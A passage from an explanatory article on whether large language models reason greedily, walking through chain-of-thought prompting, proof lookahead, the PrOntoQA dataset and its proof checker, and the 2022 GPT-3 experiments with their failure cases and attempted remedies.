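# Are large language models greedy reasoners? Chain-of-thought and the search for proofs

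## What does it mean to say that a language model reasons greedily?

A large language model is a program that continues text, such as the ones behind chatbots like ChatGPT. When given a hard question, a modern model usually writes out some reasoning before its answer. It reasons greedily if, at each step, it picks one that looks plausible at the time without systematically exploring the alternatives.

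The phrase comes from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), in which Abulhair Saparov and He He converted the written reasoning of models from the GPT-3 family into formal proofs and looked for where the proofs went wrong. "Greedy reasoner" appears only in the paper's title, without a definition, so readers have to infer its meaning from the findings.

### How a model comes to write its reasoning

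A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's network processes the text so far in a single run, called a forward pass, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The model cannot erase what it has written, so after a bad step it can only write that the step was bad and continue from somewhere else. It can therefore compare alternatives only inside the forward pass, before the next token is picked, or in the text it writes.

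Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out intermediate steps before answering. They put eight worked examples into the prompt (the text that a user gives the model), each showing the steps as well as the answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution states that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It replied 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right. Such steps are called a chain of thought, and eliciting them through the prompt is called chain-of-thought prompting. An instruction like "Let's think step by step" can replace the examples.

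On a benchmark of math word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written steps mattered. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or gave its steps after the answer, it did about as well as with no chain at all. The written steps therefore contributed to the improvement, though Wei and colleagues left open what computation inside the network produced the answer.

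A reasoning model writes steps like these without any special prompt. Developers make one by training a language model further, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version called R1-Zero, for which the company sampled 16 attempts per question and rewarded only a correct final answer and a prescribed layout, not the steps in between. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and its average score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one stage of training it also began to write "wait" much more often. In one example, it squares an equation twice, gets an unwieldy fourth-degree polynomial, then stops and returns to the original equation.

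Long reasoning is now routine. According to OpenAI's guide, its current reasoning models use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, and developers can set how much effort the model spends. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* that prompting such models to reason step by step brought marginal benefits and took 20 to 80% more time. Saparov and He ran their main tests in September 2022, on models that were prompted to reason in steps but had not been trained as reasoning models.

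### A proof as a path

A proof starts from premises, statements the prover takes as given, and reaches a conclusion by steps that each follow from earlier statements. Saparov and He built their test questions around a single rule of logic, modus ponens, which allows the conclusion "Fae is a mammal" from the premises "Fae is a cat" and "every cat is a mammal". In symbols, g(a) follows from f(a) and ∀x(f(x) → g(x)), where a is Fae, f means "is a cat" and g means "is a mammal". Strictly, a logician would first apply the general rule to Fae ("if Fae is a cat, then Fae is a mammal") and then draw the conclusion, but Saparov and He count these two steps as one hop.

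Now add three more rules: every mammal is warm-blooded, every cat is a carnivore, and every carnivore is a meat-eater. The task is to prove that Fae is warm-blooded. If each fact about Fae becomes a node and each rule an arrow, the whole problem looks like this:

```
                  ┌──> carnivore ──> meat-eater     (dead end)
  Fae is a cat ───┤
                  └──> mammal ─────> warm-blooded   (goal)
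```

A proof is a path along the arrows from the starting fact to the goal. A graph can also be turned into a proof problem. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, generate graphs by computer and turn every arrow into an English sentence, so they can make proof problems of whatever size they want.

The node "cat" is a fork, because two rules apply there. If a model writes "Fae is a carnivore", the step is valid but does nothing for the goal. Saparov and He call such a step misleading because it starts from the reference proof and leaves it. We can use the graph to check separately whether a step is valid and whether it helps, but not whether the written steps reflect how the model actually arrived at its answer.

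One way to look for the path is greedy search, which scores the options at a fork by how good they look from there, follows the best one and drops the others. Suppose "carnivore" looks better than "mammal", perhaps because texts about cats mention meat more often than body temperature. Greedy search then goes to "carnivore", then to "meat-eater", and gets stuck. If "mammal" looks better instead, the same method reaches the goal in two hops and produces a flawless proof. A reader who sees only that proof cannot tell whether the search was greedy or careful.

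Depth-first search also follows one branch to its end, but it keeps a record of the forks it has passed. From "meat-eater" it returns to "cat", a step called backtracking, then takes the other arrow and finds the goal. Breadth-first search advances along all branches together, reaching "carnivore" and "mammal" in the first round and "meat-eater" and "warm-blooded" in the second. On a finite graph, both methods find a path whenever there is one, without needing a good guess about which branch to try, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

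### How far ahead one has to look

The right branch at a fork is easy to choose when the goal is one arrow away. It is harder to choose when both branches continue for ten arrows, because nothing near the fork shows which one leads to the goal. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), a study of the type of network behind most language models, measures this difficulty by the lookahead, L, which is the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the next step. The search can stop once it reaches the goal or once all remaining branches share the same first step.

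In Fae's case, the first round produces "carnivore" and "mammal". Neither is the goal and neither branch has hit a dead end, so the next step is still undecided. The second round reaches the goal, "warm-blooded", through "mammal", which settles the next step and gives L = 2.

Saparov and colleagues also give a formula:

L = min{ |P|, max |Sᵢ| }

Here P is the path from the current fact to the goal, the Sᵢ are the competing paths that leave from the same fact and otherwise share nothing with P, and the bars stand for length in arrows. For Fae, P runs from "cat" through "mammal" to "warm-blooded", so |P| = 2. The only competitor runs from "cat" through "carnivore" to "meat-eater", so |S₁| = 2 as well, and L = min{2, 2} = 2. With both branches stretched to five arrows, L would be 5. The minimum is there because the search can end in either of two ways, by reaching the goal or by running out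 of competitors. (When the competitors are shorter than the path to the goal, the round-by-round procedure of Rameshkumar and colleagues comes out one higher than the formula, because it takes one more round to discover that those branches have ended.)

Suppose instead that the rules form a single chain with no forks, in which every cat is a mammal, every mammal is a vertebrate, every vertebrate is an animal, and so on for a thousand rules. There are no competing paths to put into the formula, so L is the number of rounds the search takes. The first round finds exactly one fact, and any path to the goal must pass through it, so the search ends there and L = 1. L would be 1 for a chain of any length, because the proof never involves a choice.

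Lookahead is also defined for each step rather than for the whole proof. If Fae's problem began one hop earlier, with "Fae is a Siamese" and "every Siamese is a cat", the first step would have lookahead 1 and the second would have lookahead 2.

To go straight to the goal, a model that writes one token at a time must pick the right branch before it has written anything about either one. Saparov and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, it must carry out the search inside the forward pass. When L = 1, the model need only find the one rule that applies, but when L = 5 it must trace five hops without writing them down, or guess. A guess between two branches is right half the time, so guessing through a proof with four such forks and no backtracking would succeed once in 16 attempts on average. If the model can backtrack in its written output, it doesn't have to do this search in the forward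 pass. A wrong branch then only adds some text, provided that the model detects the dead end and returns to the fork.

### Greedy reasoning and greedy decoding

Greedy reasoning is easy to confuse with greedy decoding, an older use of the word in language modelling. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. It concerns tokens, whereas greedy reasoning concerns the steps of an argument, and either can occur without the other. Under greedy decoding, a model will still backtrack if "wait" happens to be the most probable word after a dead end, while a model whose tokens are sampled randomly may take a different branch on each attempt without ever backtracking.

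Saparov and He used greedy decoding in their main experiments, so the decoding rule might have caused the errors. They checked this with a method called self-consistency. For each of 100 questions that needed five hops, they sampled 40 chains of thought with some randomness, grouped the chains that amounted to the same proof, and kept the proof with the greatest total weight, giving more weight to more probable chains. The share of correct proofs was 0.56, against 0.545 with greedy decoding, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a gain of several percentage points. Stronger evidence against the decoding explanation comes from questions that the model got wrong, where it gave the incorrect proof a higher probability than the correct one. A decoding rule that searched for the most probable text overall would therefore have chosen the wrong branch too.

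### The claim and what would test it

The largest model that Saparov and He tested, a version of GPT-3, wrote mostly valid steps. But when several valid steps were available, it did not systematically explore them, and it often failed to return to the correct path after taking a step that led away from the goal.

He's talk *A systematic analysis of chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* gives an example of this pattern, using invented words so that the model can't rely on facts about real animals. Alex is a numpus, every numpus is a dumpus, no numpus is fruity, and the question is whether Alex is fruity. The model needed to apply the rule that no numpus is fruity. Instead, it applied the rule that every numpus is a dumpus, which was a valid step but didn't help answer the question. It then wrote that dumpuses are impuses, which no premise supports, and reached the wrong answer.

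One such case is weak evidence that a model reasons greedily. The claim gains support if failed proofs usually leave the correct path through a valid step, if failures are concentrated at forks and become more common as the required lookahead grows, and if few proofs return to the correct path after leaving it. It loses support if the first mistake is usually an invalid step, because the weakness would then be in deduction itself, or if the model does just as badly on chains of the same length without forks, where there is nothing to choose. Regular recovery from dead ends would be more direct evidence against the claim.

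When a model takes the right branch at once and writes no detours, its text does not show whether it searched inside the forward pass or followed a heuristic that happened to work. The two can be distinguished only by testing the model on many problems with a controlled lookahead and no surface clue to the right branch. On these problems, the accuracy of a model that cannot search will fall to chance as the lookahead grows.

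## How can a written chain of reasoning be checked as a formal proof?

To check a chain of thought as a proof, a program must translate each sentence into logic, but the logical meaning of ordinary English is often unclear. Saparov and He avoided this problem by building a dataset, PrOntoQA ("Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering"), whose questions a computer first generates as formulas and then translates into very plain English. The grammar that produces the sentences also works in reverse, so a program can turn a model's sentences back into formulas and test them one by one.

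### Building a question

The generator begins with an ontology, which here means a small hierarchy of concepts, some of which also have a property. One of the printed examples looks like this:

```
cat ──> carnivore ──> mammal ──> vertebrate ──> animal
            │            │                        │
            v            v                        v
    not herbivorous  warm-blooded           multicellular
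```

Each arrow represents a rule, such as "every cat is a carnivore" or "no carnivore is herbivorous". Each ontology has 3 to 10 concepts arranged in a single line.

Next, the generator picks a concept at random, assigns an individual to it ("Fae is a cat") and moves up the line of concepts, one hop at a time, until the proof has the length the experimenters want. The proof can end at a concept or at a property. Fae's proof goes from "cat" to "carnivore" to "not herbivorous", which makes two hops. The generator then writes out all the rules as sentences, adds the starting fact and asks whether it is true or false that Fae is not herbivorous. Half the time, at random, it asks about the opposite statement instead, so that the answer is "false". It also writes the steps of the proof as sentences, which form the chain of thought. A prompt contains eight questions with their chains and answers,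 followed by a ninth question for the model to complete.

The concepts form a single line, but there are still forks, because two arrows leave any concept that has both a property and a broader concept above it. Once a model has written that Fae is a carnivore, it can conclude either that Fae is not herbivorous or that Fae is a mammal. These forks require very little lookahead. If the goal is the property, it is one hop away. If the goal is further up the line, the wrong path leads to the property and ends after one hop. The formula in the previous section gives L = 1 in both cases. A wrong choice can still matter, though. Writing down an irrelevant property adds only one useless conclusion, but if the model skips the property it needs and continues up the line, every valid step takes it further from the goal.

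Saparov and He varied the number of hops (1, 3 or 5) and the order of the sentences. In the bottom-up order, the rules appear in the order the proof uses them. The top-down order reverses this, which may make the task harder.

Saparov and He also varied the names in the ontologies. The fictional ontologies use invented words such as "wumpus" and "dumpus", so that the model can't answer from memory. The true ontologies use real names and facts, drawn from three hierarchies they wrote by hand. The false ones arrange real names at random, which can produce rules like "all mammals are cats". Comparing the three kinds shows how much prior knowledge helps a model when it agrees with the premises, and how much it hurts when it contradicts them.

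### Removing a shortcut

Early versions of the questions had a flaw that let InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 used for most of the analysis, predict "true" or "false" almost perfectly without following the rules. Suppose that Sally is a cat and the question is whether Sally is a vertebrate. The context would contain exactly one sentence about whether all members of some concept are vertebrates. If that sentence contained "not", the answer was "false", and otherwise it was "true". The model didn't need to work out whether Sally belonged to that concept.

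Saparov and He prevented this shortcut by adding a distractor sentence. The generator invents a concept with no connection to the rest of the ontology, gives it the opposite property ("every insect is not a vertebrate") and inserts the sentence at a random place. Both the property and its opposite now appear, and the model has to work out which one applies to Sally. In the Alex example from the previous section, the distractor was "every impus is fruity", and the model reached it through the unsupported claim that dumpuses are impuses.

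The fix may be incomplete. In the examples Saparov and He print, the distractor's concept appears in only one sentence of the context. A program that ignored every concept mentioned only once could still get the answer without a proof.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, give a reason to expect such leftovers. They built SimpleLogic, a dataset of puzzles about whether a person has a certain quality, given some facts and rules such as "if smart and cautious, sad". They then trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to label the answers true or false. On puzzles that needed six steps of reasoning, BERT scored 95.5% when the test puzzles came from the same random generator as the training puzzles, but 57.3% when they came from a different generator of the same kind of puzzle. Since the rules of logic were the same, BERT must have learned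 something other than those rules. One clue was the number of rules in a puzzle. More rules allow more conclusions, and in one of the samples the answer was "true" well over half the time once a puzzle had more than 40 rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that such clues are inherent in reasoning problems and that there are too many to remove together.

A correct label is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, even on carefully built questions. A correct proof is stronger evidence, because a model that guesses the label from a surface clue must still produce the steps that lead to it.

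### Turning sentences back into logic

The checking program parses the context, the gold proof (the reference proof that the generator produced) and the model's chain of thought. It keeps a list of the statements that the model has proved so far, which is empty at the start, and works through the chain sentence by sentence. A sentence passes in any of these cases:

- It repeats a premise from the context or a statement already on the list.
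- It is about an individual, as in "Fae is a carnivore", and follows from a rule whose condition the program can also prove. Here the program works backwards. It finds the rule "every cat is a carnivore" and then applies the same test to "Fae is a cat".
- It is a general rule, as in "every cat is a mammal", and the arrows in the context lead from "cat" to "mammal".

The program adds only sentences that pass to the list, so no later sentence can rely on one that failed. At the end, it counts the proof as correct if the list contains the final statement of the gold proof, regardless of whether the model answered "true" or "false".

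In Alex's case, the program passes every sentence up to "Alex is a numpus", as well as "every numpus is a dumpus", which is a premise. "Dumpuses are impuses" fails because no arrow leads from "dumpus" to "impus". "Alex is an impus" fails because no rule in the context leads to that conclusion. "Impuses are fruity" passes because it is a premise, the distractor, but "Alex is fruity" fails because it depends on Alex being an impus. The program never adds "Alex is not fruity" to the list, so the proof is wrong. One unsupported rule produced three failed sentences, so a count of invalid steps overstates the number of separate mistakes.

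### Classifying a step

Saparov and He classify each step by its validity, atomicity and utility. A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules that the gold proofs use, which are stating a premise and making a hop. It is broadly valid if it needs a stronger system of logic. The program checks for only one extra rule, which merges two general rules into a third. For example, "every cat is a carnivore" and "every carnivore is a mammal" give "every cat is a mammal". Saparov and He found no other kind of broadly valid step in the models' output. They count all other steps as invalid.

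A step is atomic if it applies exactly one rule. Stating a premise counts as its own step, so a model that goes from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" without stating that cats are carnivores has taken a non-atomic step. People often skip steps in this way.

Utility concerns whether a step leads toward the goal. A step is misleading if its premises are in the gold proof but its conclusion is not. Any other step is labelled "correct". The table applies the scheme to Fae's question, where the goal is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous.

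| Already written | Next step | Validity | Atomic? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat; every cat is a carnivore | Fae is a carnivore | strict | yes | correct |
| Fae is a carnivore; every carnivore is a mammal | Fae is a mammal | strict | yes | misleading |
| Fae is a cat | Fae is a carnivore | strict | no | correct |
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is a mammal | strict | no | misleading |
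| Fae is a cat | No cat is herbivorous | broad | no | correct |
| Fae is a cat | Every cat is a mammal | broad | no | misleading |
| Fae is a carnivore | Every carnivore is a cat | invalid | – | – |

Saparov and He call a step like the one in the first row canonical: it is strictly valid, atomic and correct.

In the definition of a misleading step, "premises" can only mean the fact from which the step starts, here "Fae is a carnivore", because the rule that carnivores are mammals isn't in the gold proof either. A step can also be labelled "correct" and still lead away from the goal. If the model continues from "Fae is a mammal" to "Fae is a vertebrate", the new step leads further from the goal but isn't misleading by this definition, because it starts outside the gold proof. In one printed example, InstructGPT goes past the property it needs and makes another valid step before it writes something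 invalid, and Saparov and He count only one misleading step. A model with a high share of canonical steps therefore deduces well, but it may still plan poorly. He used a broader definition in the talk, where a step is misleading whenever its conclusion is not in the gold proof, so every conclusion along the wrong branch would count.

### When a proof counts as correct

A proof is correct, in Saparov and He's definition, if the model's text contains a path of steps from the premises to the conclusion. They define four measures of proof accuracy, which differ in what they allow on that path:

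- Strict proof accuracy allows only canonical steps.
- "Skip" proof accuracy also allows strictly valid, correct steps that are non-atomic, so the model may leave out intermediate statements.
- Broad proof accuracy allows broadly valid steps in addition to canonical ones.
- Valid proof accuracy allows any step that is strictly or broadly valid.

They used the last and most lenient of these for their main results, because it agreed best with label accuracy.

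All four concern the path and not the whole text. Suppose a model writes that Fae is a carnivore, that Fae is a mammal and that every mammal is a cat, and then returns to the fact that no carnivore is herbivorous and concludes that Fae is not herbivorous. The text contains a misleading step and an invalid one, but the proof counts as correct, because the steps from "cat" through "carnivore" to the goal are all there and none of them depends on the mistakes. (He's slides require "every step" to qualify, which would fail this proof. The paper's definition and its algorithm both accept it.)

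This leniency is an advantage for studying greedy reasoning, because a model that tries a branch, finds nothing and comes back gets the same score as one that goes straight to the goal. The measure is less suitable for checking whether a chain of thought is free of errors, because proof accuracy can be high even when some of the sentences are false.

Like the graph in the previous section, the check covers validity and utility but not whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Even if the proof is flawless, the model may have determined its answer before it wrote the first step.

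### ProofWriter and FOLIO

ProofWriter, the dataset most similar to PrOntoQA, builds on an earlier collection of puzzles. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) introduced it in *ProofWriter*, along with a system of the same name. Its main part has five sets of 100,000 questions each, in templated English, with proofs up to five levels deep. A rule can have several conditions (for example, Charlie is quiet if Charlie is both big and young), so a proof can branch into sub-proofs, whereas a PrOntoQA proof is a single chain of steps. Some questions have more than 3,000 possible proofs, and the dataset lists them all. Tafjord and colleagues gave a proof credit only if it exactly matched one of the listed proofs.

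Each question in PrOntoQA has only one proof, which makes it easier to define a wrong turn. When a question has several proofs, a step that leaves one may belong to another. Saparov and He had two other reasons for not using ProofWriter: it does not separate true, false and fictional settings, and its generation code was not available.

Checking the text alone cannot show whether the written steps produced the answer, but the iterative version of Tafjord and colleagues' system ensures that they do. The model derives one new fact at a time, adding each to the premises, until nothing more follows. The system then looks for the question among the derived facts. The proof therefore shows how the system reached its answer, which an ordinary chain of thought is not guaranteed to do.

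*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) is less like PrOntoQA. It contains 1,430 conclusions over 487 sets of premises, written by students and researchers in natural sentences, each paired with a logical formula. In one story, there are six types of wild turkey, Tom is a wild turkey, and the premises rule out five of the types, so Tom must be the sixth. Solving this takes more than modus ponens, the rule used at every step in PrOntoQA. More than a quarter of the examples need five or more levels of reasoning, and the vocabulary has 4,351 words. But FOLIO came with labels and formulas for the premises and conclusions, and no proofs that a program could easily parse. SimpleLogic has only labels, so neither dataset could be used to find where a chain of reasoning goes wrong.

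### What the parser cannot read

PrOntoQA's parser can parse only the sentences its own grammar can produce, and it marks any other step as incorrect, however sensible. The eight worked examples in the prompt show the model the expected style, but the method could not handle a chain of thought that includes "wait, that leads nowhere", a solution to a math word problem, or an argument by elimination like the one about the turkeys. Saparov and He acknowledge that their findings cover only modus ponens, proofs of at most five hops and simple sentences.

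Later methods replace the grammar with a language model that translates each sentence into logic. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o for the translation and an automated theorem prover for the logic. The prover first determines whether the premises prove each step, refute it or do neither. The program then checks whether the provable steps together form a proof of the conclusion, so it can identify an incomplete argument even when every step is true and the answer is right. Nearly all the translated premises that the team checked on PrOntoQA's successor and ProofWriter were logically equivalent to the reference formulas, compared with 88% on FOLIO. Translation errors accumulate because each problem contains several sentences, and the prover's result for FOLIO's conclusions matched the label only 71% of the time. The method also repeats the translation when the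 result contradicts the known answer, which it can do only for questions that already have one.

Natural arguments also leave things unsaid. If Charlie was born in 2005, a reader concludes that he is at most 18 in 2023, but in strict logic this needs a further premise about ages and birth years. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) has a language model supply such premises from the source text or from common sense. The program marks a step as untranslatable, as contradicting what came before, or as ungrounded if no acceptable premise supports it. On ProofWriter, 45% of chains passed, compared with 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on tax law questions, although the model's answers were right 76 to 81% of the time. A chain also fails when the translation does, so the low pass rates do not mean that most of the reasoning was bad. A pass is more informative, since 84 to 94% of the chains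 that passed had the right answer.

When natural-language sentences are translated into logic, even the reference translation can be wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 entries of FOLIO by hand and found incorrect formulas in 42.5% of them and sentences with more than one defensible reading in 17.8%. Correcting the references raised the measured accuracy of three language models on this translation task by 11 to 23 percentage points, because some correct translations had been marked wrong.

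Proofs written by people have similar problems. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, examined 386 proofs that people had written for FOLIO's questions. A language model translated each step, and a solver then checked whether the step followed from the premises cited for it, meaning that those premises could not be true while the step was false. Only 52.3% of the proofs passed every check. Of the 230 steps that did not follow from their cited premises, 191 did follow from the full set of premises, so in most cases the writer had left a needed premise out of the citation. Ansari and Liza checked the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation and 7 to FOLIO's own formulas. In one of the human errors, the writer started from the premise that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from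 the 12th century, and wrongly concluded that it is neither.

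## What did the 2022 experiments find?

Saparov and He tested six models that OpenAI then offered through its API, which lets programs send prompts to a model. One was davinci, the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The other five were InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions: text-ada-001 (350 million parameters), text-babbage-001 (1.3 billion), text-curie-001 (6.7 billion), and text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 (175 billion each). Each experiment used 400 questions.

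Only text-davinci-002 was tested on all 18 combinations of three proof lengths (1, 3 and 5 hops), two sentence orders and three kinds of ontology. The other five models were tested on questions of one and three hops in the top-down order, again with all three kinds of ontology, which adds 30 settings for a total of 48 experiments.

Newer models have long since replaced these six. OpenAI withdrew them all from its API on January 4, 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. The models' outputs are still available in *PrOntoQA-OOD*, the online repository that holds the code, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

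### Which models succeeded

Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance, so most of the analysis concerns that model. Proof accuracy increased considerably between the 350-million-parameter model and the 6.7-billion-parameter model, but size cannot explain why text-davinci-002 stood out, since two of the models it outperformed were just as large. Saparov and He could not determine the cause. One possibility they mention is that text-davinci-002 accepted about twice as much text as text-davinci-001, but only 4 of the 400 three-hop questions with invented names were too long for the older models, and the comparison excludes those 4. Training a model to follow instructions was not enough either, since the original GPT-3 did as well as text-davinci-001 or slightly better.

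### Right labels and right proofs

A model can give the right label after a faulty proof, so Saparov and He plotted label accuracy against each of their four measures of proof accuracy, with one point per experiment. Label accuracy correlated poorly with strict proof accuracy and best with valid proof accuracy, the most lenient measure. They concluded that valid proof accuracy is the best measure of a model's reasoning and that label accuracy is an acceptable substitute for it. An earlier draft also took the correlation as a sign that GPT-3 reasoned its way to the answer instead of relying on heuristics, but the published paper omits that claim.

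Even the two more modest conclusions lack independent support, because the same correlation is the basis for both choosing the measure and trusting the labels. Each point also averages hundreds of questions, so a model that gets 60% of labels and 60% of proofs right may not get both right on the same questions. To know whether a particular right answer rests on a right proof, one still has to check the proof.

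### Length, order and familiar facts

text-davinci-002 handled questions of one and three hops quite well. At five hops it became sensitive to the order of the sentences, and with the rules in reverse (the top-down order), its accuracy fell to what Saparov and He call chance. With invented names, it got 54.5% of these proofs right.

Being right half the time is chance performance for a true-or-false label, but not for a proof. Guessing at five forks with two options each, without backtracking, would produce a correct proof about once in 32 attempts. Although text-davinci-002 got almost half of its proofs wrong, it must have chosen correctly at most forks.

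True ontologies were much easier, and accuracy did not drop between three and five hops. The model could use its background knowledge to skip hops, since it needs no chain of rules to write that a cat is a vertebrate. Familiar words alone did not help. When the ontology arranged real names at random, accuracy was slightly lower than with invented names. Saparov and He conclude that the model relied heavily on knowledge of the real world, which may be a problem in unfamiliar situations. It also makes the true ontologies a poor test of proof planning, because a model that already knows the conclusion has less need to find a path to it. (Later studies look at premise order and prior beliefs more closely.)

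### The first wrong step

In the five-hop experiments with invented names, Saparov and He classed 93.2% of the steps as strictly valid, 2.4% as broadly valid and 5.9% as invalid. These categories do not overlap, but the figures add up to 101.5%. They also give 93.2% as the share of canonical steps, which would mean that no strictly valid step was misleading. At least one figure must be wrong. A safer summary is that somewhat more than nine in ten steps were valid and about one in 17 was not.

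A high share of valid steps does not by itself show that planning is the problem, because faulty deduction alone could produce about as many failures. A five-hop gold proof has 11 sentences. If each had an independent 5.9% chance of being invalid, only 51% of chains would have no invalid sentences, which is close to the model's success rate in the top-down order.

The order of the errors is better evidence. Saparov and He looked for the first step in each incorrect proof that was not canonical. For text-davinci-002, this was far more often a valid, atomic but misleading step than any other kind. Most of the incorrect proofs also contained invalid steps, but these tended to come later. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first by taking an invalid step or skipping a step. As models got larger, these errors became rarer and misleading steps became the usual first error. The greedy reasoning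 described in the paper's title was therefore clearest in text-davinci-002, the only model that could deduce fairly well.

### A proof that went past its goal

Saparov and He print one failure in full. It concerns someone called Alex, as in the example from He's talk, but the rules are different. Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The distractor sentence is "Every yumpus is hot", and the remaining rules form this graph:

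```
                    (start)
jompus ─> rompus ─> zumpus ─> tumpus ─> wumpus ─> impus ─> dumpus ─> vumpus ─> numpus
  │         │         │         │         │         │        │         │
  v         v         v         v         v         v        v         v
 sour    not kind   feisty    small     opaque    brown   not hot     dull

(goal)
```

The correct proof goes from "zumpus" to "dumpus" in four hops, and a fifth hop gives "not hot", so the answer is "false". text-davinci-002 made the first four hops correctly. Instead of the fifth, it wrote that dumpuses are vumpuses and that Alex is a vumpus, which follows from the premises but doesn't help answer the question. It then made another valid hop to "numpus", the last concept in the chain.

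A depth-first search would now have returned to "dumpus" and tried the other arrow. Instead, text-davinci-002 wrote that numpuses are jompuses, which no premise supports, and so moved from the top of the ontology to the bottom. From "jompus" it went up to "rompus" and then to "zumpus", where it had started and could have tried the whole proof again. This time it followed the arrow down to the property, wrote that Alex is feisty and answered "true". The premises do imply that Alex is feisty, but the question was whether Alex is hot.

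The worked examples in the prompt gave the model another clue about where to stop. The settings in *PrOntoQA-OOD* fix the number of hops for each experiment, so all eight examples had five-hop proofs. A model that merely copied their length would have ended its proof at the fifth hop.

### Returning to the correct path

Some correct proofs also contained misleading steps, so text-davinci-002 sometimes recovered from them. Saparov and He counted how many steps it wrote after a misleading step before returning to the gold proof. They report that the longer the model stayed off the gold proof, the less likely it became to return.

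The evidence is a histogram of correct proofs, sorted by the number of steps before they returned to the path. It supports the simpler claim that late recoveries were rare, but it doesn't show that the chance of returning fell with each step, because the histogram would slope downwards even if that chance stayed the same. If 100 proofs leave the path and half of those still off it return at each step, 50 return after one step, 25 after two and 12 or 13 after three. To show that the chance falls, one would have to compare the returns at each step with the number of proofs still off the path, including those that never came back.

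### Two attempted remedies

The first remedy was self-consistency, in which sampled chains of thought vote on the result. In the original method, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), they vote on the final answer, on the idea that correct chains tend to agree on it more than incorrect ones do. Saparov and He applied the vote to whole proofs. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls the amount of randomness) and gave each chain s the weight

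w(s) = exp( (1/|s|) · Σⱼ log p(sⱼ | s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁) )

Here |s| is the number of tokens in the chain, and p is the model's probability for each token given the tokens before it. The weight is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so length alone does not lower a chain's weight.

As a second remedy, Saparov and He gave the model worked examples that follow a depth-first search, including the dead ends, in the hope that the model would search the same way on a new question. The usual examples contain only the shortest proof, so they never show a wrong turn or a recovery from one.

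On 100 five-hop questions with invented names in the top-down order, the search examples gave a proof accuracy of 0.55, about the same as self-consistency (0.56) and ordinary prompting (0.545). The 0.545 cannot be a share of 100 questions, but it matches 218 of the 400 in the main experiment. If the samples are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from self-consistency runs from about −9 to +12 percentage points, and the interval for the search examples is nearly the same. Neither remedy solved the problem, though either may have made a small difference. Saparov and He give only the overall accuracy for the search examples, so it is unclear whether the model failed to imitate the search or searched and still failed to find the proof. Other researchers later tried training models on such searches.

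### Why better decoding would not have helped

The probabilities of the sampled proofs are more informative than the small differences in accuracy. In one question, Polly is an impus, and the model has to decide whether Polly is angry. The correct proof climbs four hops to "yumpus" and then uses the rule that each yumpus is angry. Saparov and He print three of the sampled chains with their average log probabilities, from which the weights follow:

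| What the chain does after "yumpus" | Average log probability per token | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes that Polly is angry (correct) | −0.047 | 0.954 |
| Climbs to "rompus" and invents the rule that rompuses are not angry | −0.022 | 0.978 |
| Climbs to "wumpus" and invents the rule that wumpuses are not angry | −0.073 | 0.930 |

One of the wrong proofs has the highest weight, and it is very likely more probable than the correct proof whether probability is averaged over tokens or totaled. Longer texts usually have lower total probability, and this proof has about 1.6 times as many words as the correct one. But it would need more than twice as many tokens as the correct proof for its total probability to be lower.

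Beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial texts as candidates, can find probable texts that greedy decoding misses. But for Polly's question, even a perfect search for the most probable text would return a wrong proof, because the model assigns it a higher probability than the correct one. Any decoding rule that relies on these probabilities has the same problem.

Voting does not remove the fault either. The three proofs have such similar weights that the vote is almost a simple count, so the right proof wins only if the model writes it often enough. A program that checked the proofs could easily pick the right one, since both wrong ones depend on an invented rule, but it would be using information about validity that the model's probabilities do not supply. Saparov and He base their conclusion about decoding on examples they inspected and do not say how many of the failed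 questions fit the pattern.

### How much planning the questions required

Saparov and He conclude that the model has difficulty with proof planning. The amount of planning their questions require depends on the forks, where the only choice is between a broader concept and a property. The table applies the lookahead formula L = min{|P|, max |Sᵢ|}, from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, to each fork on Alex's path.

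| Fork | Path to the goal, \|P\| | Longest competing path, \|S\| | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| zumpus | 5 hops | 1 hop (feisty) | 1 |
| tumpus | 4 hops | 1 hop (small) | 1 |
| wumpus | 3 hops | 1 hop (opaque) | 1 |
| impus | 2 hops | 1 hop (brown) | 1 |
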